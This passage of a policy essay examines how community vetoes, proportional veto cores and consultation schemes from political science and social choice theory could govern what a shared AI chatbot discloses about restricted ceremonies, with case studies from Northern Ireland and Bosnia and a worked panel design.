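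This approach makes rights and shared preferences easier to reconcile, though economists disagree about how far. Yoshihara (2005) surveys the research and concludes that the two can generally be compatible if rights consist of permitted actions. Hammond is less hopeful because he finds that his strict conditions for respecting everyone's rights also apply to outcomes people reach through their own strategic choices.

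A community might be permitted to publish its account, attach conditions to its recordings or refuse to hand them over. Te Hiku Media exercised a right of this kind when it refused to share its speech data, and that right didn't depend on anyone's collective judgment. The hill and river communities could both publish their accounts without contradiction.

However, neither community can directly control what a shared chatbot tells everyone else. The developer sets that behaviour centrally, so the case is more like Sen's original example, with one copy of the book, than like choosing a shirt. Pattanaik and Xu criticise that example because only one person can have the book, which makes it a planner's allocation problem rather than a matter of free individual choice. A developer that writes one rule for everybody is such a planner, so their objection is weaker here than it is for private life,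 and Sen's conflict still constrains anyone who gives communities the final say over a general model.

People also want more from a right than rules about which actions are permitted. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of an employer who may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but not because of her religion. Whether the employer has violated her right depends on the motive as well as the action. Similarly, a developer might be free to leave out the hill account to keep an answer short, but not to please the river community. The two omissions would look the same to people outside the company.

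## Giving groups the power to block

A developer could promise a veto to any community that claims authority over itself, whether or not Indigenous consent amounts to one. If communities can only block disclosures, their vetoes can't give a model contradictory rules, as can happen when two communities each have the final say. But vetoes have other drawbacks, which grow as more communities hold them.

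### More vetoes, fewer changes

Suppose each community with a veto has a 5% chance of objecting to a proposed rule, independently of the others. The chance that none of them blocks it is then 0.95 to the power of the number of communities.

| Veto holders | Chance that a rule survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

Twenty communities that would each accept 19 rules out of 20 could therefore block almost two thirds of all rules between them. With 570 veto holders, roughly the number of federally recognised tribes in the United States, a rule would have a 0.3% chance of surviving even if each had only a 1% chance of objecting.

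Real objections aren't independent. Communities that restrict their ceremonies tend to dislike the same rules, and if all twenty always objected together, a rule's chance of survival would be back at 95%. Developers would also redraft rules they expected someone to block. The calculation is most realistic for a constitution that has to satisfy communities with very different concerns.

A blocked proposal leaves the existing rule in place, so vetoes favour the status quo. Suppose a single rule sets how much detail a model gives about any community's ceremonies, from 0 (nothing) to 10 (everything). One community wants 2, and another, which runs a public festival, wants 10. Each has a veto and accepts only changes that bring the rule closer to what it wants. If the rule is now at 8, it cannot change, because the first community blocks any increase and the second blocks any decrease. If it is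 now at 0, both would accept any increase to a level below 4.

The default that applies when no proposal passes matters more here than who holds a veto. General chatbots start out willing to discuss most topics, so a community that wants restraint needs a cautious default as well as a veto. But if the default is silence, anyone who benefits from silence can preserve it by blocking every alternative. For example, a council could block every proposal that would let a model discuss the council's finances.

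### Selling a veto

A veto can be valuable even to someone who doesn't mind the proposal. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, and every member had to agree. Turkey first objected that Sweden sheltered Kurdish militants. President Erdoğan later linked Turkey's consent to its stalled bid to join the European Union and its purchase of American fighter jets. The Turkish parliament approved Sweden's entry in January 2024, and within days the US government approved the sale of the jets.

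Economists call this kind of bargaining "hold-up." Suppose a new rule is worth $1 million to a developer and would cost 20 communities nothing. The developer needs every community's consent, so each can demand up to $1 million. If their demands total more than that, the rule fails even though no community objects to the rule itself.

A community that charges for the use of its own ceremony is selling something that belongs to it, which isn't hold-up. Hold-up occurs when a community demands something unrelated to a rule in return for not blocking it. How much it can demand then depends on how badly the developer wants the rule, not on how much harm the rule would do. Outsiders also struggle to tell a sincere objection from a bargaining position.

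### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. Unionists want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists want a united Ireland. Since the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, any 30 members have been able to sign a petition of concern about a measure. The measure then needs cross-community support instead of a simple majority, so either unionists or nationalists can defeat it. The petition is meant to ensure that the Assembly takes key decisions on a cross-community basis, according to the UK government's *The Fourth Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism* (2022).

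Members signed 115 petitions between 2011 and 2016, but they blocked fewer than 115 measures because they often signed separate petitions against different parts of the same bill. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* counts 31 bills and motions in all, including welfare reform, same-sex marriage and three attempts to reprimand politicians.

Before 2022 a single party could use the petition if it had 30 members, and the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had 38. The political scientist Jon Tonge told MPs that the petition "clearly was used as a veto" in those years, often by the DUP alone, according to Hansard's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021). In November 2015 a narrow majority of the Assembly voted for same-sex marriage, but a DUP petition blocked it, and gay people in Northern Ireland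 had to wait until the UK Parliament changed the law in 2019. The DUP had used a safeguard for two communities against a different minority. *The mechanism which eats itself*, a study of the years 1998 to 2017, finds that members also used petitions to block business on minority rights, including language and culture.

In a 2020 deal called New Decade, New Approach, the parties promised to use petitions only in the most exceptional circumstances and as a last resort, according to the UK government's *First Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism*. Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland's community veto problem been solved?* (2026), a report on a seminar in Belfast, describes the legal changes that followed in 2022. The 30 signatures must now come from more than one party, and at least 30 members must confirm the petition after a 14-day cooling-off period. Members can no longer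 use a petition to stop a disciplinary motion or a motion without legal effect. Two further reforms, a committee check on equality grounds and a review of which subjects the petition should cover, are still outstanding.

The new rules did not prevent a dispute in November 2026 over a bill that would have required a workforce plan for Irish-medium education. The DUP organised a petition against the bill with the support of the other unionist parties. Although 43 of the 73 members present voted for the bill, it failed because it lacked cross-community support, as Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports.

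At the seminar, the legal scholar Alex Schwartz called the claim that this bill would harm unionists "strained". He would presume that a petition is justified on subjects such as flags, language and national identity, unless others showed that the measure does no appreciable harm to another community. Somebody would have to judge the harm, and he thinks some supervision by judges is probably inevitable.

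Schwartz also measured how the petition changes each party's power, using indices of how often a party's vote would decide the result if every combination of parties were equally likely. Since 2016, the Alliance Party, whose members register as neither unionist nor nationalist, has had about 41 percentage points less absolute voting power under cross-community voting than it would under simple majority voting. Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, used to benefit but now loses power too, and only the DUP gains. The additional requirement leaves fewer winning combinations, so a party that can use the veto may still decide fewer votes than it would under majority rule. A community that welcomed a veto for itself without considering how many others would get one could lose power in the same way.

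### Bosnia's vital national interest procedure

The constitution that ended Bosnia's war in 1995 divides power among three "constituent peoples", the Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Each has five delegates in the House of Peoples, the upper house of parliament. According to a 2023 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, everyone else belongs to a category called "Others", which covers ethnic minorities and people who don't identify with any one group, for instance because their parents come from different ones. Others have no delegates in the House of Peoples, so they have no veto there.

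The website of the Parliamentary Assembly of BiH sets out the procedure:

1. A majority of one people's delegates declares that a proposed decision would destroy a vital interest of that people.
2. The proposal then needs a majority of the delegates from each of the three peoples who are present and voting.
3. If a majority of another people's delegates objects to the declaration, a commission with one member from each people has five days to resolve the dispute.
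4. If it fails, the case goes to the Constitutional Court for an urgent review.

In 2017, for example, two of the commission's three members disagreed that a proposed law harmed the Bosniaks' vital interest. The commission recorded that it had found no solution and sent the case on, according to a ruling by the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina. The court's account, *Unblocking the Parliamentary Assembly*, acknowledges that this work is unusual for a constitutional court because it brings judges so close to lawmaking.

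Delegates used the procedure only four times in one 11-year period. By April 2022 Bosniak delegates had used it 14 times and Croat delegates twice, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Christian Schmidt*, an opinion piece that takes the Croats' side. Politicians have little need for this procedure because they also have a stronger veto, the entity veto, which lets representatives of either of the country's two regions stop a law without a court reviewing their reasons. The low figures therefore aren't a good measure of how much vetoes matter in Bosnia.

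A dispute in 2013 shows that a claimed vital interest can have little to do with the subject of the law being blocked. The Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina had struck down the law on personal identification numbers, and parliament failed to replace it in time. Newborns could not get a number, and large protests followed in Sarajevo. The BiH Dayton Project reports that Bosniak delegates then blocked a new law because they considered the urgent procedure for passing it a threat to their people's vital interests. In September the court rejected their claim on procedural grounds, holding that a proposal to consider a draft law urgently was not a "decision".

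The veto of April 2022 targeted changes to the election law that Croat delegates had proposed, so a veto can also protect the rules by which its holders gain their seats. Similar powers exist in the parliaments of the two regions. Avaz's *Komšić urges Constitutional Court that provisions on vital interest be declared unconstitutional* reports that Željko Komšić, a member of Bosnia's presidency, has asked the court to strike down regional provisions that, in his view, let the constituent peoples declare anything they like a vital interest. He also objects that nobody else has this power.

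### Why some people defend vetoes

Many defenders of group vetoes rely on consociational theory, which holds that deeply divided societies need power-sharing governments, proportionality, self-government for each community and mutual vetoes. Majority rule works best when today's losers can hope to win next time. Unionists governed Northern Ireland from 1921 to 1972, and nationalists had good reason to refuse any new parliament in which that could happen again. David Ford, then leader of the Alliance Party, criticised the overuse of petitions but accepted their original purpose. He says in The Detail's *Petition of concern* that there was a clear understanding that one side should not be able to settle key issues alone.

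Counting vetoes also misses some of their benefits, because a majority that expects a veto will consult the minority first and drop its own worst ideas. A rarely used veto may therefore be working well, or it may be redundant, as in Bosnia, and the count alone doesn't show which.

The argument from peace doesn't apply well to AI developers, who can release a chatbot whether or not a small community agrees. It has more force when the developer needs something from the community, such as recordings of its language. The argument from anticipation applies better, because a developer that knew a community could block a rule about its ceremonies would have a strong reason to talk to the community before drafting one.

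### Moulin's proportional veto

An absolute veto gives a group of 40 people as much power to block as a group of 40,000. Social choice theorists have studied a milder version, in which larger groups can block more options. It grew out of a procedure that the economist Dennis Mueller proposed in 1978. Each voter adds one proposal to a list that also contains the status quo, and the voters then take turns striking off the option they like least, which leaves one option that is nobody's last choice.

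Hervé Moulin extended the idea from individuals to groups in 1981. Under his rule, a group that makes up a share t of the voters blocks an option if

all its members prefer more than a share 1 − t of the menu to that option.

The options that no group blocks form the **proportional veto core**. Moulin proved that at least one option on a finite menu always survives.

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) illustrates the conflict with 100 people and three options. Sixty people rank them a, b, c, and forty rank them b, c, a. A majority vote picks a, which the forty rank last. The forty can block a because they prefer two thirds of the options to it, and a group of their size needs more than 60%. The sixty can't block b because they prefer only one third of the options to it and need more than 40%. All 100 people together can block c because they all prefer b.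 The core therefore contains only b, which everyone ranks first or second.

In the panel example, the community's 40 members make up 4% of the voters. They can block a rule only if all of them prefer more than 96% of the options to that rule.

| Options on the menu | Options the 40 members can block |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 |
| 26 | 1 |
| 51 | 2 |
| 101 | 4 |

With 25 options, even a member's last choice ranks below exactly 96% of the menu, and blocking requires more than 96%. With 26, it ranks below 96.2%, which is enough. If the panel votes only on whether to adopt the rule, there are two options, so the proportional veto works like majority rule, and a group needs more than half the voters to block either option.

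Only 36 of the members oppose the rule about ceremonies. If all 36 ranked it last, they could block it on a menu of at least 28 options. Together with the 96 outsiders who also oppose it, they would need a menu of only 8. The blocking rule checks whether any group could block an option, so the developer doesn't have to know who belongs to the community, and an outsider gains nothing by falsely claiming membership.

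### Choosing one option from the core

Ianovski and Kondratev calculate that with random preferences, few options and many voters, the core contains half the options on average. They propose a procedure called veto by consumption to pick a winner. Each voter "eats" her least favourite remaining option, and all voters eat at the same speed. When an option is gone, the voters who were eating it move on to their least favourite of those left. The last option left wins.

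The three-response example from the discussion of ratings shows how the power to block can help a minority. The full explanation beat the community's published account by 515 votes to 485 and won the Borda count, with a referral to the community far behind.

Under veto by consumption, 868 people start by eating the referral and 132 start on the full explanation. By the time the referral is gone, the 132 have eaten 15% of the full explanation. Then 485 people eat the full explanation and 515 eat the published account. The 485 finish first because of the head start, so the published account wins.

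The community could not have done this alone. Of the 132 people who started on the full explanation, 96 were outsiders. If those outsiders had ranked the published account first, the full explanation second and the referral third, only 36 people would have started on the full explanation. They would have eaten less than 4% of it before the referral was gone, and the full explanation would have won.

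### Power over the menu

The members' power depends heavily on who writes the list of options. Suppose a developer lists 26 options and then adds another wording of the full explanation. The members can still block only one option, so they can't block both wordings. The developer could also add a rule that nobody wants, such as that the AI should mock ceremonies. If the members rank that rule last, it uses up their veto. They then prefer only 25 of the 27 options, or 92.6%, to the full explanation, which is too few to block it.

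Even an honest menu offers limited protection. Suppose the outsiders and the members rank 26 options in exactly opposite orders. The members can block one, but the 960 outsiders can block 24, including all of the members' favourites. The only option left is the members' second-worst, so the community gains very little if that rule reveals almost as much as the worst one.

Some constitutions also rank their principles by priority. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) extends Moulin's idea to such lists by making objections weaker further down. If the 40 members had the same three least favourite principles, they could keep any of the three out of first place on a list of 100. By position 51 they could object only to their shared last choice, and from position 76 they could object to nothing. This suits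 principles that compete for priority, but it is less suitable for restricted knowledge, because a principle that permits disclosure can do harm even at the bottom of the list.

### The Habermas machine

A language model can write endless versions of a rule, so a fixed list of options is often unrealistic. Google DeepMind's Habermas machine, which Michael Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, is meant to write a statement that a divided group can accept. Each person first writes an opinion. A language model drafts 16 group statements, another model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting method called the Schulze rule picks a winner. The machine repeats this until it has four winners. The people then rank those four, and the Schulze rule picks one. In a test with a citizens' assembly, groups that used the machine moved towards a common position.

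Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the Schulze rule is majoritarian. A statement that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote wins, no matter how slim its majorities are or how much the minority dislikes it. In the three-response example, the Schulze rule would choose the full explanation. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average across their experiments, but Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for every group, so they propose the proportional veto core.

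A share of the options has no obvious meaning when the number of options is unlimited. Chooi and colleagues therefore weight statements by a probability distribution, such as how often a particular language model would write them. A group with 4% of the voters can block a statement if the statements that every member likes better make up more than 96% of what the model would write.

They imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. Any group with more than 1% of the voters could block the insult. But under the Schulze rule, a slight majority that enjoyed the insult could make it win even if 99 of 100 drafts were neutral, because the number of similar drafts doesn't affect the result.

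The weights also stop a developer from weakening the members by adding a reworded copy to the menu. But someone still has to choose the distribution, and the choice can decide the result. For example, the members can block all full explanations if the language model proposes them 3% of the time, but not if it proposes them 5% of the time.

Chooi and colleagues say that voters should broadly accept the distribution. They suggest using a neutral language model, or statements written from the perspectives of randomly chosen voters. The second suggestion would be bad for the community in the panel example, even though it sounds fair. If every participant contributed a draft, about 868 of the 1,000 drafts might call for full explanations, and the members could block at most 39 of them. This kind of weighting protects minorities from fringe proposals, but the proposal this community objects to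 is popular.

### Finding a statement that few would block

To find a suitable statement, Chooi and colleagues draw a large sample from the distribution. They pick a voter at random, remove the remaining statement that voter likes least, and repeat until one is left. The winner is probably within a margin, ε (epsilon), of the core. This margin makes blocking harder, because a group with a share t of the voters must prefer more than 1 − t + ε of the statements to the one it opposes.

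The required sample grows quickly as the margin shrinks, though it doesn't grow with the population. A margin of 4 percentage points would leave a 4% community with no power, because it would have to prefer more than 100% of the statements. With a margin of 2 points, the formula in the proof requires about 340,000 statements for a 95% chance of success. Nobody could read that many, so AI models would have to predict people's choices, and such models tend to be least accurate for small communities.

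The formula covers the worst case, and the method needed far less in experiments. Chooi and colleagues simulated 100 American voters and had a language model write a statement for each voter on six political topics. The voting methods used only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers then calculated each winner's critical ε, the smallest margin at which no group among all 100 voters could block it (0 is best).

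| Method | Average on abortion | Average on healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze rule | 0.0108 | 0.0030 |
| Most first choices wins | 0.0865 | 0.0158 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 |

Veto by consumption did best on all six topics. The Schulze rule's scores were several times worse but still small. On abortion, an extra margin of about one percentage point would usually have protected its winner from any objection. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to the worry about the Habermas machine. Choosing the statement with the most first choices did much worse, and on every topic it did worse than picking at random.

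Chooi and colleagues also had a language model write its own compromise. With a mixed population, it did nearly as well as veto by consumption. When all the voters were conservatives and the model was given only the topic, abortion, its average score was 0.28, worse than the 0.18 for a random statement. Adding descriptions of the voters improved its score to 0.11, but veto by consumption scored 0.001. All the voters were simulated, so the exact figures may not carry over to people. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a model to predict what an unusual community would accept.

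### Societal consent

A developer may want to know which options are acceptable before choosing one. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) call the set of acceptable options societal consent in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* Each person ranks the options and marks which ones she accepts. A rule then turns these answers into a collective set, which may contain every option, none, or anything in between. Someone else chooses from the set later.

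Dong and colleagues give three reasons to block an option:

- **Too little support:** too few people accept it.
- **Harm to a minority:** accepting it would come at a disproportionate cost to a united minority.
- **A clearly better option:** for example, everyone accepts another option but some people reject this one.

The simplest method adopts any option that a set share of people accept, such as half. The rule about ceremonies would pass easily, with 86.8% accepting it. It would pass whether the other 132 people were scattered and had mild objections or all put the rule at the bottom of their lists.

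For the second reason, they adapt Moulin's idea into the **disapproval veto core**. A group can block an option under the same size condition as before, but only if none of its members accepts that option. This stops people from blocking an option they find acceptable merely because they prefer others. It also leaves the core very permissive, because an option with almost no support can stay in it if its opponents don't agree on enough better options.

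Their **approval-weighted veto core** fixes this by comparing a group's size with the number of people who accept the option, instead of with the whole population. A group blocks an option that none of its members accepts if

size of the group / number of people who accept the option > share of the menu that the group does not unanimously prefer to it.

If everyone outside a group of s people accepts the option, the group's blocking power is s / (n − s), where n is the number of voters. For the 40 members, this is 40/960, or 4.2%, instead of 4%. A group of 400 would go from 40% to 67%. The formula gives large minorities much more power and small ones only slightly more. No option passes if more people reject it than accept it. In the panel example, the 36 objecting members could block the ceremonies rule on a menu of 25 options if they all ranked it last, compared with a menu of 28 under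 the disapproval veto core.

The third reason could help a small community much more. Dong and colleagues compare options in pairs and ignore everyone who accepts both. Suppose the whole panel accepts the published account, and 868 people also accept the full explanation. The other 132 accept only the published account, and nobody accepts only the full explanation. The published account wins and the full explanation is ruled out, although 515 people prefer it. The published account would still win if up to 131 outsiders accepted the full explanation but rejected the published account. A community with a restricted ceremony may do better by finding an alternative that most outsiders accept than by relying on its power to block.

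### Results on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on real and artificial votes. In CoVal, the dataset closest to value specification, annotators ranked four AI responses to each of 319 ethical prompts and could mark responses as unacceptable. The other datasets covered nine surveys of voters in real elections, 600 artificial votes, priorities for kidney transplants, and moral choices for self-driving cars.

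In 50 of the 319 CoVal votes and 37 of the 60 kidney votes, accepting every option with majority support let through one that a minority group was large enough to block. The disapproval veto core never did this, but in 52 CoVal votes and every election, kidney and self-driving vote, it accepted options that most people rejected. In the election surveys, the least popular option it accepted typically had the support of only 4% of voters. The approval-weighted version avoided both problems on every dataset, as it is mathematically guaranteed to do.

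In 175 CoVal votes, the annotators all accepted at least one response. In most of those votes, rules that didn't use the third reason still let through responses that somebody had rejected. Dong and colleagues' combination of pairwise comparison and the approval-weighted version removed these responses, sometimes leaving only one or two options.

These figures measure how often each rule breaks a principle its designers chose, not whether the people affected would regard the result as consent. CoVal also had only four responses per prompt, so under the disapproval veto core a group needed more than a quarter of the annotators to block even the response it liked least. A 4% community could not have blocked any response in any of the 319 votes.

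Dong and colleagues assume that people answer honestly, and they leave strategic voting to future work. Ianovski and Kondratev had already shown that a voter who fears the worst outcome in the core can efficiently work out how to manipulate the core. If outsiders knew that the members were relying on a shared last choice, some might also propose worse options just to draw the members' veto away.

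### What proportional rules leave out

Moulin's rule and its variants treat groups of the same size alike. Forty people who have no interest in ceremonies have as much power over the AI's rule about ceremonies as the 40 people who perform them. The performers also have as much power over how the AI discusses tax law as over how it discusses their own rituals. This is an advantage when the aim is to protect minorities in general, because nobody has to decide which minorities deserve protection. But a community that claims authority claims it over a particular subject, and these rules don't give a group more power over one subject than another.

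They also don't recognise the community as a body. A decision by its council counts only if it changes how individual members vote, so societal consent isn't the same as community consent, even when the community gets what it wants.

A developer could try to give a community authority by increasing its members' blocking power on questions about themselves. Dong and colleagues describe blocking as a game in which all voters have equal budgets to spend on excluding options, and they study what happens when everyone's budget grows. If only the members' budgets grew, each member would need more than 12.5 times the standard budget for the community to block one of two options. The outsiders could still block the other, leaving no options. The model would then follow the developer's fallback.

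## Limited powers for communities and a worked design

A developer could give a community powers that fall between blocking nothing and blocking everything. Legislatures and courts use several such powers, which the developer could borrow and combine.

### Five limited powers

The table gives the trigger for each power and suggests who could settle disputes about it.

| Power | Trigger | Who rules on disputes |
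|---|---|---|
| Consultation with published reasons | The developer plans a rule that would affect a community in ways others wouldn't feel | A reviewer who can send the decision back but not change it |
| Delay and a second vote | The community's representatives object in writing | A reviewer who checks only the deadline and who signed |
| Veto on listed subjects | The community refuses a rule on a listed subject | Someone independent, who decides whether the rule falls under the list |
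| Supermajority override | A community has blocked a rule | The body that votes on the override |
| Expiry with review | A fixed date arrives | A reviewer who looks at fresh evidence |

**Consultation** already has a usable standard in English law. A public body must consult while its proposal is still taking shape, give people enough information to respond intelligently, allow adequate time and conscientiously consider the responses. AI companies have no such duty. Anthropic has promised to share what it learns from its talks with religious and cultural groups. But as ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026) points out, it does not list the traditions it consulted, so a community can't check whether anyone put its view to the company. OpenAI came closer to publishing reasons after its collective alignment study, when it identified two areas where practical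 difficulties had kept it from adopting participants' proposals.

Even an enforceable duty to consult may not change the result. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that the London borough of Haringey had consulted residents unlawfully about reducing help with their council tax, because it hadn't told them about the alternatives. The court did not order a new consultation. Companies also find advice easier to use when it improves the model's behavior on their own tests. After a session on how people form character, Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments, and Claude misbehaved less on several internal tests. A community's request that the model say less about a ceremony doesn't offer the company that kind of improvement.

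**A delay** gives the losing side time to persuade people. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, after which the House of Commons can pass them without its agreement, as it did in 2004 to ban hunting with dogs. In the panel example, 368 of the 864 outsiders who support the rule about ceremonies would have to change their minds to deny it a majority. That is unlikely unless they learn something new or vote on a different text. The developer also has to decide whether the model keeps explaining ceremonies during the delay. If the model continues, the developer can wait for the delay to end. If the model stops, the community gains by prolonging the talks, so the delay needs a fixed limit.

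Kosovo's constitution gives deputies in seats reserved for minorities a veto only on listed subjects. Laws on matters such as language, education, religious freedom and cultural heritage need a majority of these deputies as well as an overall majority. A similar list would stop a community from using a veto over an AI's answers about tax as a bargaining tool. Its weakness is that either side could misclassify a rule. A developer could present the rule about ceremonies as a rule about thoroughness, and a community could present its leaders' finances as sacred, so neither should have the final say on which subject a rule belongs to.

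**An override** lets a large enough majority defeat a veto, as two thirds of each house of Congress can do to a US president's. A two-thirds threshold would not protect the community in the panel example, where 86.8% support the rule. With the members' votes unchanged, their veto would survive only if no more than about 69% of outsiders supported the rule. A panel drawn from other communities that restrict some of their knowledge would be a better body to hold the override. These communities would understand the claim, though they might also back one another's vetoes out of habit.

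**Expiry** forces people to reconsider a power only if the review is real. The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 required places with a record of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Congress intended the requirement to be temporary but renewed it several times, most recently in 2006 for 25 years, while still choosing the places by data from the 1960s and 1970s. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula for choosing them as out of date. For a rule about ceremonies, a review should check whether the community still restricts the knowledge and whether the model follows the rule. The restriction should stay in force while a review is pending, because otherwise the developer could end it by delaying the review.

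### Separate rules for separate settings

All five powers assume one rule for every user. A developer can avoid some conflicts by allowing different rules in different settings.

A community could run its own model. It could adapt Claude's constitution, which Anthropic has released under a licence that lets anyone copy and alter it. It could also adapt an existing model instead of training a whole one. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* recommends low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. If the original contains a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the add-on's change to that table could be the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. For that table, the community would train 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. Many communities would still need money and technical help.

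The paper proposes that communities license these add-ons to game companies and revoke the licence if a storyline is insulting. Revocation may not achieve much unless the contract also forbids the company from removing the add-on and using the original model to portray the community instead.

Members who dislike the community's version could train their own. The paper's example is a faction of "bankers for Bitcoin" who disagree with how other bankers want to appear. Separate versions work for portrayal, since a game can include both kinds of banker, but not for secrecy. If the four members who support the rule about ceremonies trained a version that explained everything, the others could not undo the disclosure.

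For a chatbot that advises voters, *Decentralising LLM Alignment* favours shared oversight and answers that cover a range of reasonable views over a separate model for each party, because separate models could leave voters in echo chambers. A general chatbot that answers questions about a community's wars and leaders is more like the voting adviser than the game.

**A local layer** changes part of a shared model's behaviour for users in one place. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. A layer may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows localisation to override only guidelines, the lowest level of principles, except where the law requires more.

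These limits make it harder for a government to get its history rewritten, but also for a community to get a ceremony withheld, since leaving out most of the details probably counts as changing the substance. When the law requires an omission, OpenAI promises to tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. Such a notice would suit restricted ceremonies well. A nation with its own statute on sacred knowledge would have a better argument for this treatment than one that had only made a request, although OpenAI might deny that the statute applies outside the nation's territory.

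A developer could also offer **several defaults**. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its work pointed toward "multiple defaults, each reflecting different perspectives and value systems". This could work well for etiquette. Many Aboriginal Australians avoid naming or showing people who have recently died, and Australian broadcasters warn viewers before they do so. A default that gave the same warning would help those who want it without burdening anyone else. But someone has to decide which default each user gets. If users choose, a curious outsider will choose one that explains the ceremony. A developer that assigns defaults by location or apparent religion will often guess wrong.

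None of these arrangements controls what a general model tells outsiders, such as the student in Lisbon. To protect restricted knowledge, a rule has to apply to questions about that knowledge, whoever asks them.

The rule also has to outrank the user's instructions. If it were one of OpenAI's defaults, a user could get the full explanation by insisting on it. But OpenAI says it only imposes hard rules that could limit intellectual freedom when it believes they are necessary. A community that wants reliable restraint is therefore asking for a kind of rule that OpenAI tries to use rarely.

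### Claims that limit a community's power

Ayahuasca, a brew that many Amazonian peoples use in ceremonies, can interact dangerously with common antidepressants. Someone who takes antidepressants and has booked a retreat needs to know that, even if a community objects to outsiders discussing the ceremony. OpenAI has committed to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in products such as ChatGPT. A community's power should not limit that commitment, and in most cases it can easily avoid doing so, because an AI can warn about drug interactions without describing the ceremony's songs.

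Ayahuasca also belongs to no single community, since dozens of peoples and several Brazilian churches use it. If one people restricts its songs and another publishes similar ones, the first can reasonably ask a model not to attribute the published songs to it. It can't ask the model to ignore what the second has chosen to share, since both claims have the same basis. When two communities claim the same song, somebody has to decide whose permission counts, or the model has to follow the stricter request until the communities agree.

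Outsiders also have a strong interest in history and criticism, because a nation's wars affected its enemies and a church's political campaigns affect nonmembers. If a community sincerely believes that outsiders misunderstand these things, that supports a right to reply to them but not to silence them.

Members who disagree with their leaders need protection whether they want looser limits or stricter ones. Some want to talk about their own lives, including ceremonies they took part in, so a restriction should cover what the model supplies, not what users tell it. A woman writing about her own initiation should be able to get help with her draft. The model can't verify who she is, but it discloses nothing by editing what she has already written. Other members may want stricter limits, for instance when a council has sold the right to film a ceremony that belongs to one clan.

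### The panel example from start to finish

The scheme below combines all five powers. A community can veto rules on one listed subject, knowledge that its own customs restrict. Three reviewers settle disputes. The developer chooses one, the community chooses another, and those two choose the third. A written objection suspends the disputed part of a rule for up to 90 days, during which the model withholds only the details in question. The reviewers can override a veto if somebody's safety or rights strictly require the information. A restriction expires after two years unless the community asks to renew it.

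The developer first divides the question by subject. The proposed rule would have the AI explain any community's ceremonies in full to anyone who asks, and it covers three subjects. The whole panel decides how the AI should describe ceremonies that anyone may attend, because that is a general question. The choice of which details of a restricted ceremony to withhold is on the list. Safety, history and the conduct of the people who run a ceremony are not on the list, so the ordinary rules apply to them.

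The developer next considers **membership**. It writes to the nation's elected council, which replies that the ceremony belongs to a religious society whose elders should speak about it. The developer also interviews a random sample of members and, separately, the four panel members who support the rule. It doesn't need to check whether all 40 panel members belong, because the veto depends on the society's objection, not on a count of members' votes.

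At **the hearing**, the elders explain that anyone may watch the public dance and that the nation's website describes it, but the songs and the preparation of initiates are restricted. An anthropologist printed both in the 1930s, and the elders want the model not to repeat those pages. They can identify the pages without revealing anything new. Two of the four dissenting members say that relatives in distant cities have no other way to learn the songs. The elders agree to teach members who contact the society, which is less convenient than asking a chatbot but partly answers their objection.

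The developer then **redrafts the rule**:

> The AI explains ceremonies that communities hold or describe openly. If a community has registered part of a ceremony as restricted, the AI describes the ceremony in general terms, says that the community restricts the rest, and tells the user whom to ask. It always gives information people need for their safety, and it answers questions about history and how people were treated.

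Unlike a plain veto of the original rule, the new text doesn't stop the AI from explaining a festival whose hosts want publicity.

Suppose that 700 outsiders and 34 members support the new text in the second vote, giving it 73.4% support, compared with 86.8% for the original. The scheme still adopts the new text, because the original covers a listed subject on which the community has objected. Anyone who thinks the majority should always get its first choice will therefore reject the scheme. The majority still controls everything outside the restricted details. If it had voted the new text down, those details would have stayed withheld, the model's previous behaviour would have continued for everything else, and the developer could have tried another draft.

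Finally, the developer **publishes its reasons**. It reports both votes, says that it accepted the elders' claim over the songs and the preparation of initiates, and explains why it rejected two members' request for open access. It can do this without describing the restricted material.

The developer still has to find out whether the model obeys. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and it has published a set of tests that checks many of the Spec's requirements with a small number of examples. That would not be enough here. If n independent test questions produce no disclosure, the developer can be 95% confident only that

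rate of disclosure < about 3 / n

After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such tests. The tests should include attempts to trick the model, since ordinary questions will make it look safer than it is. The developer would have to repeat the tests for every new model.

The scheme has other drawbacks. Curious people could use a public register to find restricted ceremonies, so some communities may prefer a confidential entry or none. If 500 communities each registered one ceremony and each case took a week, a single panel would need almost ten years to review them all. Undisputed entries should therefore take effect without a hearing, provided that anybody can challenge them later.

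### A claim that should fail

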